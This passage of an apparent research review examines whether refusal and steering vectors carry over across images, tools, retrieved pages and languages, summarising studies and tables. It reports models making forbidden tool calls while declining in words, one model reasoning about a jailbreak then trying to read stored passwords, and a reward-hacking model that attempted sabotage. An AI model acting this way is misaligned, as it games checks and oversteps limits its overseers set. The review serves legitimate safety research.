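In the speech model Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee could distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at layer 8, but removing the direction there changed $G$ by only 0.10. The information was present well before the layers where removing it had a large effect, though the templates probably made it easier to detect.

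Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, found the opposite mismatch, where models refuse questions they have the information to answer. They told three vision-language models to decline whenever an answer was uncertain or not clearly visible, and the models then declined many harmless questions they had previously answered. Suppressing refusal-related activations brought answers back, so the models still had information about the picture when they refused.

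### Does an image push activations away from refusal?

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, proposed that adding an image moves activations toward the region that the text model treats as harmless. They compared requests containing pictures with versions that replaced each picture with a caption. In two older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, a classifier trained on text activations was about 90% accurate on text but only 60% on pictures, and it labeled about 70% of the harmful picture requests as safe. Even blank images moved activations in this direction.

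A shift can't be the whole explanation. If an image only moved every activation by the same amount, a classifier trained on picture activations would separate harmful from harmless requests as well as before. It reached only about 65%, so the harm signal was also weaker or less consistent.

To correct the shift, Zou and colleagues changed each picture activation to

$$x' = x_{\text{image}} - \hat s \hat s^{\top}\left(x_{\text{image}} - x_{\text{caption}}\right)$$

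where $\hat s$ points from harmful to harmless text requests. This gives the activation the same component along $\hat s$ as the captioned version and leaves the rest alone. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, harmful answers to requests with pictured text fell from 69.3% to 39.7%, below the 49.2% for text requests. The component along $\hat s$ evidently affects refusal, but the method takes it from a caption that may spell out the harm.

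Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, ran a cleaner test that needs no caption. They took harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused without an image. When an image was added, the model refused only 15.9% of them. They then computed the average shift that harmless images cause in the model's activations and subtracted it at layer 16. This raised the refusal rate to 61.9%, restoring 55% of the lost refusals, while subtracting a random vector of the same length had no effect. They tested five models at three layers each, and subtracting the shift worked significantly better than subtracting a random vector in 13 of the 15 cases.

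The size of this effect depends heavily on how one counts refusals. Yin and colleagues first counted replies that opened with a typical refusal phrase. When a judge model rated the replies instead, 81% to 95% of the requests with images already got a refusal, and the average gain from subtracting the shift fell from 41 points to 8. The first method may have missed many of the refusals because they were worded differently.

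The shift is thus a plausible partial cause in models that become less safe when an image is present. In two of these, Pixtral-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting the shift restored many refusals, as measured by the phrase count. A general push toward the harmless side is a less likely explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B, where a blank image makes refusal more likely. An image could shift activations in those models too, but toward refusal. Zhang and colleagues measured only behavior, so their results don't show whether that happens.

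## Does refusal in chat carry over to tool calls and tool results?

Tools change both what goes into a model and what can come out, while pictures and speech change only the input. Experiments with tools often make three changes at once: the prompt lists tools, the model can act instead of answering in words, and tool results add text the user didn't write. Any of these could explain why a model that declines to give out someone's home address in chat looks it up when it has a directory search tool.

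### Declining in words while making the call

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models mock tools for work in fields such as finance, law and education. Most requests were for protected data, and many used role-play or similar framing meant to weaken refusal. Across 17,420 runs, they used fixed rules to record whether each model attempted a forbidden call, and classified its final text by searching for refusal phrases. The table gives results as percentages of the harmful runs, first with neutral instructions, then with added instructions to check that each call was appropriate.

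| Model | Attempted a forbidden call | Attempted one and declined in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 → 5 | 2 → 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 → 27 | 21 → 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 → 43 | 4 → 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 → 62 | 4 → 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 → 36 | 8 → 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77 → 40 | 7 → 4 |

Even with the safety instructions, models made a forbidden call while declining in words in 219 runs. A model that never declines scores zero in the last column, so a low figure there isn't reassuring by itself. The share of written refusals that came with a forbidden call is more informative. When the instructions encouraged tool use, that share was 79% for GPT-5.2 and 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

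Some of these runs may be late refusals, and so less contradictory than they look. Cartagena and Teixeira graded the text that followed the last call, so a model could have fetched some records and then refused to pass them on because the contents turned out to be sensitive. 167 of the 219 runs contained exactly one forbidden call, which fits this explanation fairly well.

In other runs, the model seems to have recognized the problem but not refused. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the prompt was an attempt to get around its safety guidelines. It then tried to read four stored passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would stop anything improper.

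Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found the same split with plain harmful requests and smaller models. They gave seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, 296 harmful requests, each with a web address, and one tool for fetching the page. The models wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of their calls, so the refusals are less likely here to be a reaction to the fetched text. The share ranged from zero in Mistral-7B to 47% in Mistral-Nemo-12B.

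Fetching a page is much milder than exporting patient records, and a model could use the page to answer safely. But on average across the models, 74.5% of the responses that followed a call were harmful.

### The same request with and without tools

Neither of these results shows whether the model would have refused the same request in a plain chat. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested this with 2,304 prompts arranged in triples. Each triple presents the same request in a plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus wording that presses the model to comply. Half of the triples, 384 per model, make harmful requests. The study uses fixed rules to check each tool call for any of 20 forbidden actions, such as asking for protected health data or leaving out a required approval.

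Their main measure is *conditioned divergence*, the share of requests refused in chat that still led to an unsafe call:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{refused in chat and unsafe call with tools}}{\text{refused in chat}}$$

The table gives percentages for the ordinary tool prompts. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from its totals.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat ($\Delta$) | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
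|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 29 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 23 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63 | 13 | 24 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 14 |

If refusal carried over completely, $\Delta$ would be zero, and if it had no bearing on tool use, the last two columns would match. Llama made unsafe calls about half as often for requests it had refused in chat as for the others, while the difference for Qwen was small. These differences may overstate how much refusal carries over, because the requests that a model refuses in chat are probably the more blatant ones.

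A low $\Delta$ doesn't necessarily mean that refusal has carried over either. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so much of its apparent safety comes from calling tools less often in general. The measure also misses harmful answers in prose. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but when it didn't fetch, it gave a harmful answer 64.5% of the time.

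Pressure in the prompt raised $\Delta$ from 52% to 66% in Qwen and from 29% to 35% in Mistral, but did not raise it in the other three models. Compared with neutral instructions, instructions that stressed safety lowered $\Delta$ in every model, though unevenly. It fell from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

Whether a model calls a tool depends on what the request is for. When Nawal and colleagues paired the same web addresses with a request for a summary, the models fetched the page at least 95% of the time, compared with 8% to 90% for the harmful requests. They also rewrote 147 harmful requests one part at a time. Replacing the requested action (such as explaining how to produce something) with a neutral one changed the rate of calls by 19 percentage points on average, while replacing the harmful topic changed it by 8. The rewriting also changed the vocabulary and sometimes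 made requests less natural, so the change in purpose may not account for all 19 points.

### Offering a tool or asking for an action

Gupta and colleagues' tool prompts name specific tools and their chat prompts mention none, so the two differ in wording as well as in whether tools are available. By contrast, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, kept the text of each harmful request fixed and changed only the surrounding instructions and the list of tools. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that three of their eight models refused and the average over all eight.

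| Setting | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-31B | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 94.1 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 92.2 |
| Instructions for an agent, no tools | 96.3 | 96.9 | 92.1 | 94.3 |
| Tools offered, told to answer in prose | 55.1 | 81.1 | 85.7 | 76.5 |
| Same, but with general instructions that favor calls | 39.5 | 73.0 | 79.1 | 68.9 |
| Tools offered, told to call them | 9.6 | 29.5 | 67.3 | 53.0 |

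Telling a model that it is an agent made little difference to refusal. Offering tools lowered refusal in all eight models, even though the user's message asked for an answer in prose. Offering tools accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop, depending on the model, or 23% to 62% with the milder general instructions.

The list of tools always included the function needed to carry out the harmful request, along with seven general tools such as email and web search. The results therefore don't show that the presence of tools alone weakens refusal, and the list isn't comparable to the blank picture that made several commercial models more cautious. A closer comparison would offer only tools that are useless for the request.

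The scoring also changes between the second and third rows of the table. A judge model classified replies as refusals or not when there were no tools, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues checked for a call to the harmful function when there were. A drop in refusals in the third row therefore means that models called the function after being told to answer in prose, so this setting doesn't fully separate the effect of being offered a tool from that of choosing an action. A harmful answer in prose would not count as compliance, which could hide part of the drop.

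Some of the refusals in plain chat that disappear when the models are given tools may have had little to do with harm. The requests come from a benchmark for agents and ask for actions that a chat model can't perform. In plain chat, the eight models also refused between 23% and 61% of the benchmark's harmless requests, not counting replies that cited only missing tools.

### A weaker signal or a higher threshold?

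Suppose a model refuses in chat whenever its harm signal exceeds 3, and a certain request produces a signal of 4. With tools, the signal for the same request might fall to 2, and the model would comply because it failed to recognize the harm. Or the signal might stay at 4 while the threshold rises to 5, in which case the model would recognize the harm but still comply.

Gupta and colleagues found some evidence that the refusal signal is weaker when a model has tools. They computed each model's refusal direction from chat prompts, then measured how far each prompt's activation lay along it just before the model began its response. With tools, this value fell significantly in four of the five models (all but Llama). In all five, a lower value predicted an unsafe tool call, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance.

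They tested whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls by resetting it in each tool run to its value in the matching chat. The table shows the effect on those calls.

| Model | Unsafe calls that disappeared (%) | Replaced by a safe call (%) | Replaced by no call (%) | Remaining calls that were unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24 | 9 | 15 | 89 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 | 6 | 13 | 93 |
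| Command R 7B | 34 | 6 | 29 | 92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90 | 3 | 87 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13 | 3 | 9 | 96 |

When restoring the signal prevented an unsafe call, the model usually made no tool call at all and rarely made a safe one instead. In every model except Gemma, most of the unsafe calls remained. Gemma's 90% is based on few calls, since only 13% of its 300 test prompts (about 39) had led to an unsafe call.

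Not making a tool call is the right result when a request is harmful, but the refusal direction also suppresses legitimate tool use. Steering Qwen toward refusal as strongly as possible without garbling its output reduced unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but it also reduced tool use on harmless requests from 66% to 48%. Weaker steering did better in Mistral, lowering unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing tool use on harmless requests.

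It's also doubtful that these directions capture refusal well. Projecting out a true refusal direction should make a model refuse less, but projecting out Qwen's direction raised its refusal of harmful chat requests from 78% to 94%, and projecting out a corrected version of Gemma's raised refusal from 66% to 100%. Only Command R's direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves ordinary text mostly undisturbed. All five directions come from layers more than 80% of the way through the model, where the decision to refuse may already be partly made. The small effect of restoring the signal is therefore weak evidence that refusal matters little for tool calls.

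Rodríguez and colleagues' results favor the explanation that models need a stronger harm signal to refuse when they have tools. They computed a harm direction from chat prompts and used it to tell harmful from harmless prompts in the tool setting, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91, only somewhat lower than the 0.81 to 0.95 in chat. They then compared refusal rates at similar levels of this harm signal. In all eight models, the level at which the model refused half the requests was higher with tools than in chat. Among the third of requests with the weakest harm signal, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools.

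They did find that activations move along the harm direction when tools are present, but the activations moved about as far along random directions, so the shift seems to be a general effect of the different prompt. The same effect could explain part of the drop that Gupta and colleagues measured.

However, chat and tool use don't seem to share one mechanism that only has a different threshold in each setting. The refusal directions for different languages were nearly parallel, but the harm directions for chat and tools had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71. Rodríguez and colleagues also selected, for each setting, the neurons that contributed relatively more to the harm signal there than in the other setting. In all seven models of conventional design, switching off a setting's own neurons weakened its harm signal more than switching off the other setting's neurons did. The signal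 is therefore built up somewhat differently with tools. Because the researchers measured the effect on the signal and not on the model's behavior, this result doesn't show that those neurons control refusal.

Recognition of harm seems to carry over to tool use better than refusal does. We can't tell from the activations whether this is because safety training used mostly text. Training in tool use rewards models for making calls, so it could also have raised the threshold for refusing.

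### Training on refusals in plain text

A more direct test is to train a model to refuse in text and then check whether its tool calls change. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool call, and the harmful requests were different from the 296 in the test.

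The training carried over to tools in three models. The share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. These are relative reductions of about 68%, 65% and 28%. All three models remained usable, still fetching the page for at least 94.9% of the harmless requests.

Of the other four models, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also dropped to 80.7% on harmless ones. If the test had included only harmful requests, some of this damage could have looked like successful transfer. The researchers trained each model only once, with the same recipe, so it's unclear whether the models really differ or whether a gentler recipe would have worked in all of them.

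They also steered the models along a refusal direction computed from text alone. Compared with a random direction, this cut harmful calls by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 33 in Hermes-3 and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, but raised them by 12 in Qwen2.5-7B. Training carried over cleanly in the same three models where steering reduced harmful calls. With so few models this could be chance, but it could also be explained by refusal in text and the decision to call a tool sharing more of their internal computation in some models than in others.

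*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper from Anthropic, found a sharper split between chat and agentic tasks. It studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had then begun to misbehave more widely, for example by attempting sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the improvement largely failed to carry over to agentic tasks, where the misbehavior persisted. This misconduct is broader than failing to refuse, but the gap between chat and agentic tasks is of the same kind.

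Current models from the same company show a smaller difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports tests in chat, in the coding agent Claude Code and in tasks where the model operates a computer. The figures are percentages, measured without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products.

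| Model | Harmless responses to harmful chat requests | Refusals of malicious coding requests | Refusals of malicious computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 94.7 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.3 | 83.6 | 93.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.1 | 90.7 | 85.7 |

Every model did better in chat, by about 3 to 13 points, but these gaps don't measure transfer because the requests and scoring differ between columns. A chat response counts as harmless if it safely redirects the user, while the other two columns count only refusals. Comparisons between models are easier to interpret because all four faced the same tests. Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rate in coding and the highest in computer use, which suggests that refusing with tools isn't a single skill.

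Refusal in agents can also change while chat behavior barely does. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on harmful requests overall but refused malicious coding requests much more reliably. It also refused more of the legitimate coding requests.

### What a retrieved page changes

The findings above concern the decision to call a tool. Tool results can also weaken refusal, even when they are ordinary web pages that contain no instructions to the model. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* with 320 harmful requests and 1,405 real pages. They fixed which page each model received, so its search skills couldn't affect the result. A judge model scored the responses from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance. The table gives average scores for eight open models.

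| What the model received | Harm score |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.80 |
| A relevant page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| A relevant page, fetched with a tool after the harmful request | 2.66 |
| A relevant page, fetched with a tool before the harmful request | 2.44 |
| An irrelevant page, fetched with a tool after the harmful request | 1.72 |

Most of the effect comes from the page's content. Pasting the page into the prompt raised the score by 0.67, compared with 0.86 when the model fetched it with the tool. When the model fetched an irrelevant page, the score was slightly lower than for the request alone, so having the tool and fetching a page were not enough by themselves to weaken refusal here.

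The KU Leuven experiment, where offering tools lowered refusal before the tools returned anything, used a different setup, which may explain the different result. Its models had tools that could carry out the harmful act, and the researchers counted tool calls. Here the only tool reads web pages, and the judge scored the written answer. A tool may weaken refusal mainly when it can do what the user asked.

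Nawal and colleagues attribute the remaining effect of the tool to a kind of commitment, in which a model that has acted on a harmful request by fetching the page becomes less likely to refuse. When the model fetched the page first and received the harmful request only in the next message, the score fell in seven of the eight models, by 0.22 on average. Adding a harmless exchange before the request lowered the score by only 0.10, so the longer conversation doesn't explain the whole drop.

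Surprisingly, even pages that argue against the harmful act or warn about its risks raised the average score by 25%, from 1.80 to 2.25. The increase appeared in seven of the eight models and was statistically reliable in five. Pages that directly supported the act raised the score further, to 2.91. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat until it received a page of emergency instructions for fire wardens that covered only evacuation and reporting.

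In that example and many like it, the harmful details in the response were absent from the page, so they must have come from what the model already knew. Nawal and colleagues suggest that any text on the topic makes the model more likely to use this knowledge. In support of this, masking the topic's key terms restored refusal even though the page still argued against the act. Alternatively, a relevant page may make the request look like an ordinary reading task, and masking the key terms would weaken that impression too. The pages for and against an act also differed in length, source and vocabulary, so comparing them is less reliable than comparing ways of delivering the same page.

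The effect was much smaller in most of the commercial models tested. Pages opposing the harmful act raised the score by 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, and by 0.22 in DeepSeek-V3. Only the two Gemini models, at 0.39 and 0.61, approached or exceeded the open models' average of 0.45. The timing of the fetch also had a less consistent effect. In DeepSeek-V3, fetching the page before the harmful request made the responses 0.37 points more harmful.

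## Do steering vectors from one language or medium work in another?

A refusal direction taken from one well-covered language usually works in another. Steering vectors can also control ordinary traits, such as the topic of a sentence, its style or the color a model identifies in a picture. These traits are in some ways a cleaner test of transfer, because any model that writes German can write about animals in it, while whether a model refuses in Thai depends partly on whether its developer included Thai in the safety training.

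### Steering German text with English sentences

Schut and colleagues tested this with a set of 72 words. For "animal", the procedure works like this:

1. Take ten English sentences that contain the word and average the model's activations on them. Subtract the average for a comparison set of sentences to get a topic vector.
2. Give the model the start of a German sentence that could end in many ways, such as one meaning "She loves spending time with her".
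3. While the model writes, add the topic vector with a weight of 5. Also add a language vector (German minus English) with a weight of 10, which pushes the model to write in German.
4. Count a success if the sentence contains a German word for animal, such as "Tier" or "Haustier", and doesn't collapse into repetition.

If seven of ten German openings succeed, the English vector scores 70%. The researchers then repeated the test with a topic vector made from German sentences. In four large models, English vectors generally did better than vectors from the language the model was writing in, and their results depended less on the choice of layer.

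This favors an English-centered representation over a neutral one. Suppose, as before, that a concept has a squared length of 1 and a language-specific component adds 0.25. In a neutral representation, the English and German vectors both have $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 89%, of their length along the concept. They should work equally well in German text, or the German vector should work better if its German component helps the model choose German words. In an English-centered representation, the English vector lies entirely along the concept and the German vector still has 89% of its length along it, so the English vector should work better, as it did.

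As noted earlier, a neutral space with cleaner English activations could give the same result, especially with only ten sentences per word. Schut and colleagues also seem to have used one weight for all languages, which could suit English vectors best. Vectors for the same topic in different languages had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, which is too approximate to distinguish a neutral space from an English-centered one. With the invented lengths above, the similarity would be 0.8 for every pair of languages in a neutral space. In an English-centered space, it would be 0.89 for pairs that include English and 0.8 for the rest.

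### Good sources and good targets

Metaphors and idioms are often hard to translate. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm carry over between six languages. They made each vector from up to 500 figurative texts and an equal number of literal image captions in the same language. They asked a model to continue a literal caption, added the vector while the model read the prompt, and had a judge model decide whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech.

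Each of the 408 comparisons used a different combination of model, figure of speech, source language and target language. On average, a vector from another language raised the rate of the intended figure from 12.1% to 20.4%. The increase was statistically significant in 233 comparisons, and six showed a significant decrease. Metaphor gained most, at 17.2 percentage points, followed by idiom (5.6), irony (5.1) and sarcasm (1.0).

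The table gives the rates for Qwen3-8B, one of the four models. The last column uses a language's own vector after projecting out the mean of the other languages' vectors.

| Language of the text | No steering | Own vector | Vector from one other language | Mean of the others' vectors | Own vector without the shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 8.6 |
| Chinese | 14.7 | 28.0 | 24.1 | 28.7 | 24.2 |
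| Bengali | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Spanish | 5.4 | 12.9 | 19.4 | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Italian | 7.6 | 23.2 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| German | 7.8 | 20.2 | 27.2 | 27.7 | 11.4 |

A language can be a good source of vectors and a poor target for them. In this model, Bengali vectors raised the rate in other languages by 18.9 points on average, but vectors from other languages did not raise it in Bengali text. German showed the opposite pattern, with an average gain of 6.7 points as a source and 19.4 as a target. German may be a weak source because two of its three vectors were made from only 200 figurative examples each.

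A steering vector for a figure of speech transfers well only if the model can tell figurative from literal text in the source language and can write figures of speech in the target language. When asked directly for the figure of speech, Qwen3-8B produced it in 20.8% of its Bengali texts and Ministral-3-8B in 61.1%. Vectors from other languages also worked better on Ministral's Bengali than on Qwen's, raising Ministral's rate from 8.3% to 13.3%. But poor writing ability can't fully explain the weak transfer to Bengali, because Qwen3-8B wrote far more Bengali figures of speech on request than it ever did when steered.

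Removing the shared part made a language's own vector less effective in all 24 combinations of model and language. In English and Spanish, it left Qwen3-8B's rate below its unsteered rate. In Italian and Chinese, most of the effect remained, so those vectors evidently contain something useful that the other languages' vectors lack.

Some of what carries over may be general style rather than a particular figure of speech. The vectors contrast figurative text with image captions, so they also capture other differences between the two. When Liu and colleagues steered with vectors for figures of speech other than the intended one, the rate of the intended one still rose on average. But the average gains stayed positive when they replaced the captions with literal text from the same sources as the figurative examples.

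These results also weaken the case for an English center. In all four models, the mean of the other languages' vectors worked better in English text than English's own vector. If the English vector were the pure concept, no mixture of other languages' vectors should work better. The neutral version predicts this, because averaging over five languages shrinks the language-specific part from a squared length of 0.25 to 0.05 and raises the share along the concept from 89% to 98%. But each language's examples came from a different dataset, so the English ones may just have been worse. Both studies would fit the idea that each language gives a noisy estimate of a shared direction, and that the best estimate depends on the model and the examples.

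Transfer also seems to weaken as two languages' representations become less alike. Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, trained vectors that move a language's activations toward those of equivalent English text. When they applied one language's vector to another, it helped less if the model represented the two less similarly. This is modest support, because they tried only six pairs, such as Japanese and Chinese, chosen for their similarity. Their vectors also improve a model's handling of a language rather than adding a trait to its writing.

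### Using text vectors to read pictures

When a vision-language model is built from a text-only model, researchers can take a vector from the text model and add it to the vision-language model. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) first tried this with color in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange image and added a vector for "red", found in its text-only base model, to the image's activations. As they increased the vector's strength, the model's most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange, and then to red above 75.

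They then tried to make three models more accurate. For spatial relations, they averaged the text model's activations at words that express them and subtracted the average for other words in the same sentences. They chose the best layer and strength on several hundred practice questions about images and tested the result on 150 new ones. The table gives the percentage of spatial questions answered correctly.

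| Model | No vector | Added to the question's text | Added to the image | Added to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |

Most of the gain came from steering the activations of the typed question. This shows that a vector can still work after the training that adds vision, but it is weaker evidence that text vectors work on the representation of an image. Adding the vector to the image alone changed the score by between −1 and +5 questions out of 150, which could be chance. On counting, a similar vector never raised the score by more than four questions, wherever the researchers added it.

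Gains were larger on five other sets of images, where the researchers kept the same layer and strength. The vectors raised accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.0 for the best written instruction. Much of that gain comes from CLEVR, a test of counting simple shapes, where Idefics3-8B rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. Without CLEVR, the average gain is about 4.5 points. Before steering, Idefics3-8B scored lower on CLEVR than on a harder version of the same test, so the vector may have corrected a habit in how the model answered rather than improved its ability to see the shapes.

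### Moving vectors between writing and drawing

Some newer models generate both text and images with the same weights, one token at a time. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between text and images in both directions in three of these models (UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid). For each of eight concepts, they made a text vector from 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and an image vector from 100 pairs of pictures edited to differ in the same way.

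A judge model compared each steered output with an unsteered one, both unlabeled, and picked the one that showed more of the concept. The researchers averaged each vector's success rate over a range of steering strengths. They then divided the transferred vector's average by that of the *native* vector, which was made in the medium being steered. A ratio of 1 means the two vectors worked equally well. The table gives averages over the three models and three depths in the network.

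| Concept | Text vector used on images | Image vector used on text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion (sad or happy) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Color (blue or red) | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Distance | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Chaos (peaceful or chaotic) | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Position (left or right) | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The near-perfect ratios for text vectors applied to images probably overstate how well they transfer. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the native image vectors scored only 0.44 and 0.43 out of 1 in the middle layers, so a text vector could match them without working well. UniAR's ratios are more trustworthy because its native image vectors scored 0.83. In its middle layers, the ratios average 0.84 from text to images and 0.74 from images to text. Steering for left and right mostly failed even with native vectors, so that row is not evidence about transfer.

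Vectors for traits specific to text or images had recognizable effects in the other medium. A vector for formal language, made only from sentences, led UniAR to generate pictures with people in suits and tidier laundry. A vector for low image resolution made UniAR's writing shorter and vaguer, and some descriptions mentioned a blurry view or said that the writer wasn't sure what they were doing.

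This happened even though the models' activations for text and images are far apart. In UniAR's middle layers, the average activation for happy pictures was 53 times as far from the average for happy sentences as from the average for sad pictures. But the direction from sad to happy was similar in both media, with a cosine similarity of 0.47. Subtracting one picture's activations from another's cancels what all pictures have in common, much as subtracting one English sentence's activations from another's cancels what English sentences have in common.

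### What a need for greater strength implies

Zeng and colleagues used larger strengths to steer images with text vectors than with native image vectors. The maximum was 1.5 times as large in UniAR, 3.3 times in Emu3.5 and 3 times in Liquid. When they steered text, the maximum was the same for both kinds of vector.

A simple calculation shows why a transferred vector might need more strength. Let $\hat n$ be the native direction and $\hat v$ the transferred one, both of length 1, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Then

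$$\hat v = \cos\theta\,\hat n + \sin\theta\,\hat u$$

where $\hat u$ is at a right angle to $\hat n$. To push the activations a distance $s$ along $\hat n$, one has to add $\hat v$ with strength $s/\cos\theta$. This also pushes them $s\tan\theta$ along $\hat u$. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, the figure for topics in different languages, the strength has to rise by a factor of 1.25 and the unwanted push is 0.75 times as long as the useful one. At 0.47, the factor is 2.1 and the unwanted push is 1.9 times as long. If the unshared part does nothing for the trait, it acts as noise, and enough noise makes the output incoherent.

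The need for greater strength therefore suggests that a direction is only partly shared. It is less clear whether the unshared part does much damage. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, image vectors made text less fluent than native text vectors did at middle strengths, as the calculation suggests. The results for text vectors used on images fit the calculation less well. The researchers set each maximum strength just past the point where outputs broke down, so the higher maximums mean that it took a stronger text vector than native image vector to break image outputs. Perhaps the unshared part of a text vector lies along directions that hardly affect images.

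A test with deliberate noise also suggests the damage can be small. When Zeng and colleagues averaged a text vector with a random direction of the same length, its score for steering text fell only from 0.56 to 0.50. The transferred image vector scored 0.47. The calculation assumes that only the native direction affects the trait, which can't be right for Emu3.5. Its text and image vectors for emotion were nearly at right angles (a similarity of 0.09), yet the text vector still made the model's pictures happier or sadder.

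Measuring how much languages or media share by steering strength would require finding the strength at which each vector produces the same effect, then comparing output quality at those strengths. The published ratios compare each vector over its own usable range of strengths, so they understate what is lost in transfer.

A single fixed strength can hide transfer instead. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, combined vectors for traits such as humor and formality, made only from English data, with vectors for the output language. With fixed strengths, the average score over nine models was 70.6 out of 100 in English, 57.2 in German and 26.5 in Arabic. They then kept the directions but trained a small function to set each strength from the model's current activations,

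$$\alpha = w^{\top}h + b$$

and the scores rose to 82.5, 85.1 and 79.7. The scores also depend on whether the model wrote in the right language, so they don't isolate the English trait vectors. Still, the low Arabic score evidently came largely from badly chosen strengths and not from directions that don't work in Arabic.

### Does steering transfer better than training?

A steering vector might work in another language or medium, because a developer can add it with any kind of input, and the subtraction that produces it removes much of what is specific to its source. But none of these studies also trains a model on the same trait and compares how far the vector and the training carry over.

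The closest comparisons of steering with fine-tuning test transfer to new answer formats and tool calls, rather than to other languages or media. In Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy test, steering carried over to a new answer format but fine-tuning did not. Nawal and colleagues used both methods to extend refusal from text to tool calls. Training worked without breaking tool use in three models. It reduced harmful calls more than steering did in two of them and less in the third. This comparison is rough because only the steering figures are relative to a random direction.

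Steering also has an advantage in many of these experiments that has little to do with generalization. The vector came from the source alone, but researchers adjusted its layer or strength for the target. Gan and colleagues used questions about images to choose the layer and strength, and Zeng and colleagues set a separate range of strengths for each model and direction of transfer. A fair comparison would match steering and training so that they have equal effects in the source language or medium, then test both on the target without further adjustment.

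## Does a fact edited in English text change everywhere?

A knowledge edit, unlike a steering vector, takes effect only when the input produces a matching key inside the model. A fact edited in English can therefore change in Hindi only if the Hindi question also produces a matching key.

### One fact, step by step

To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, as in the earlier example, a developer using ROME first chooses a layer to edit. ROME's inventors traced which parts of the network contribute to recalling a fact, and their results pointed to the MLPs in the middle layers. Verma and colleagues instead tried nine layers and kept the one where English edits worked best, which was layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

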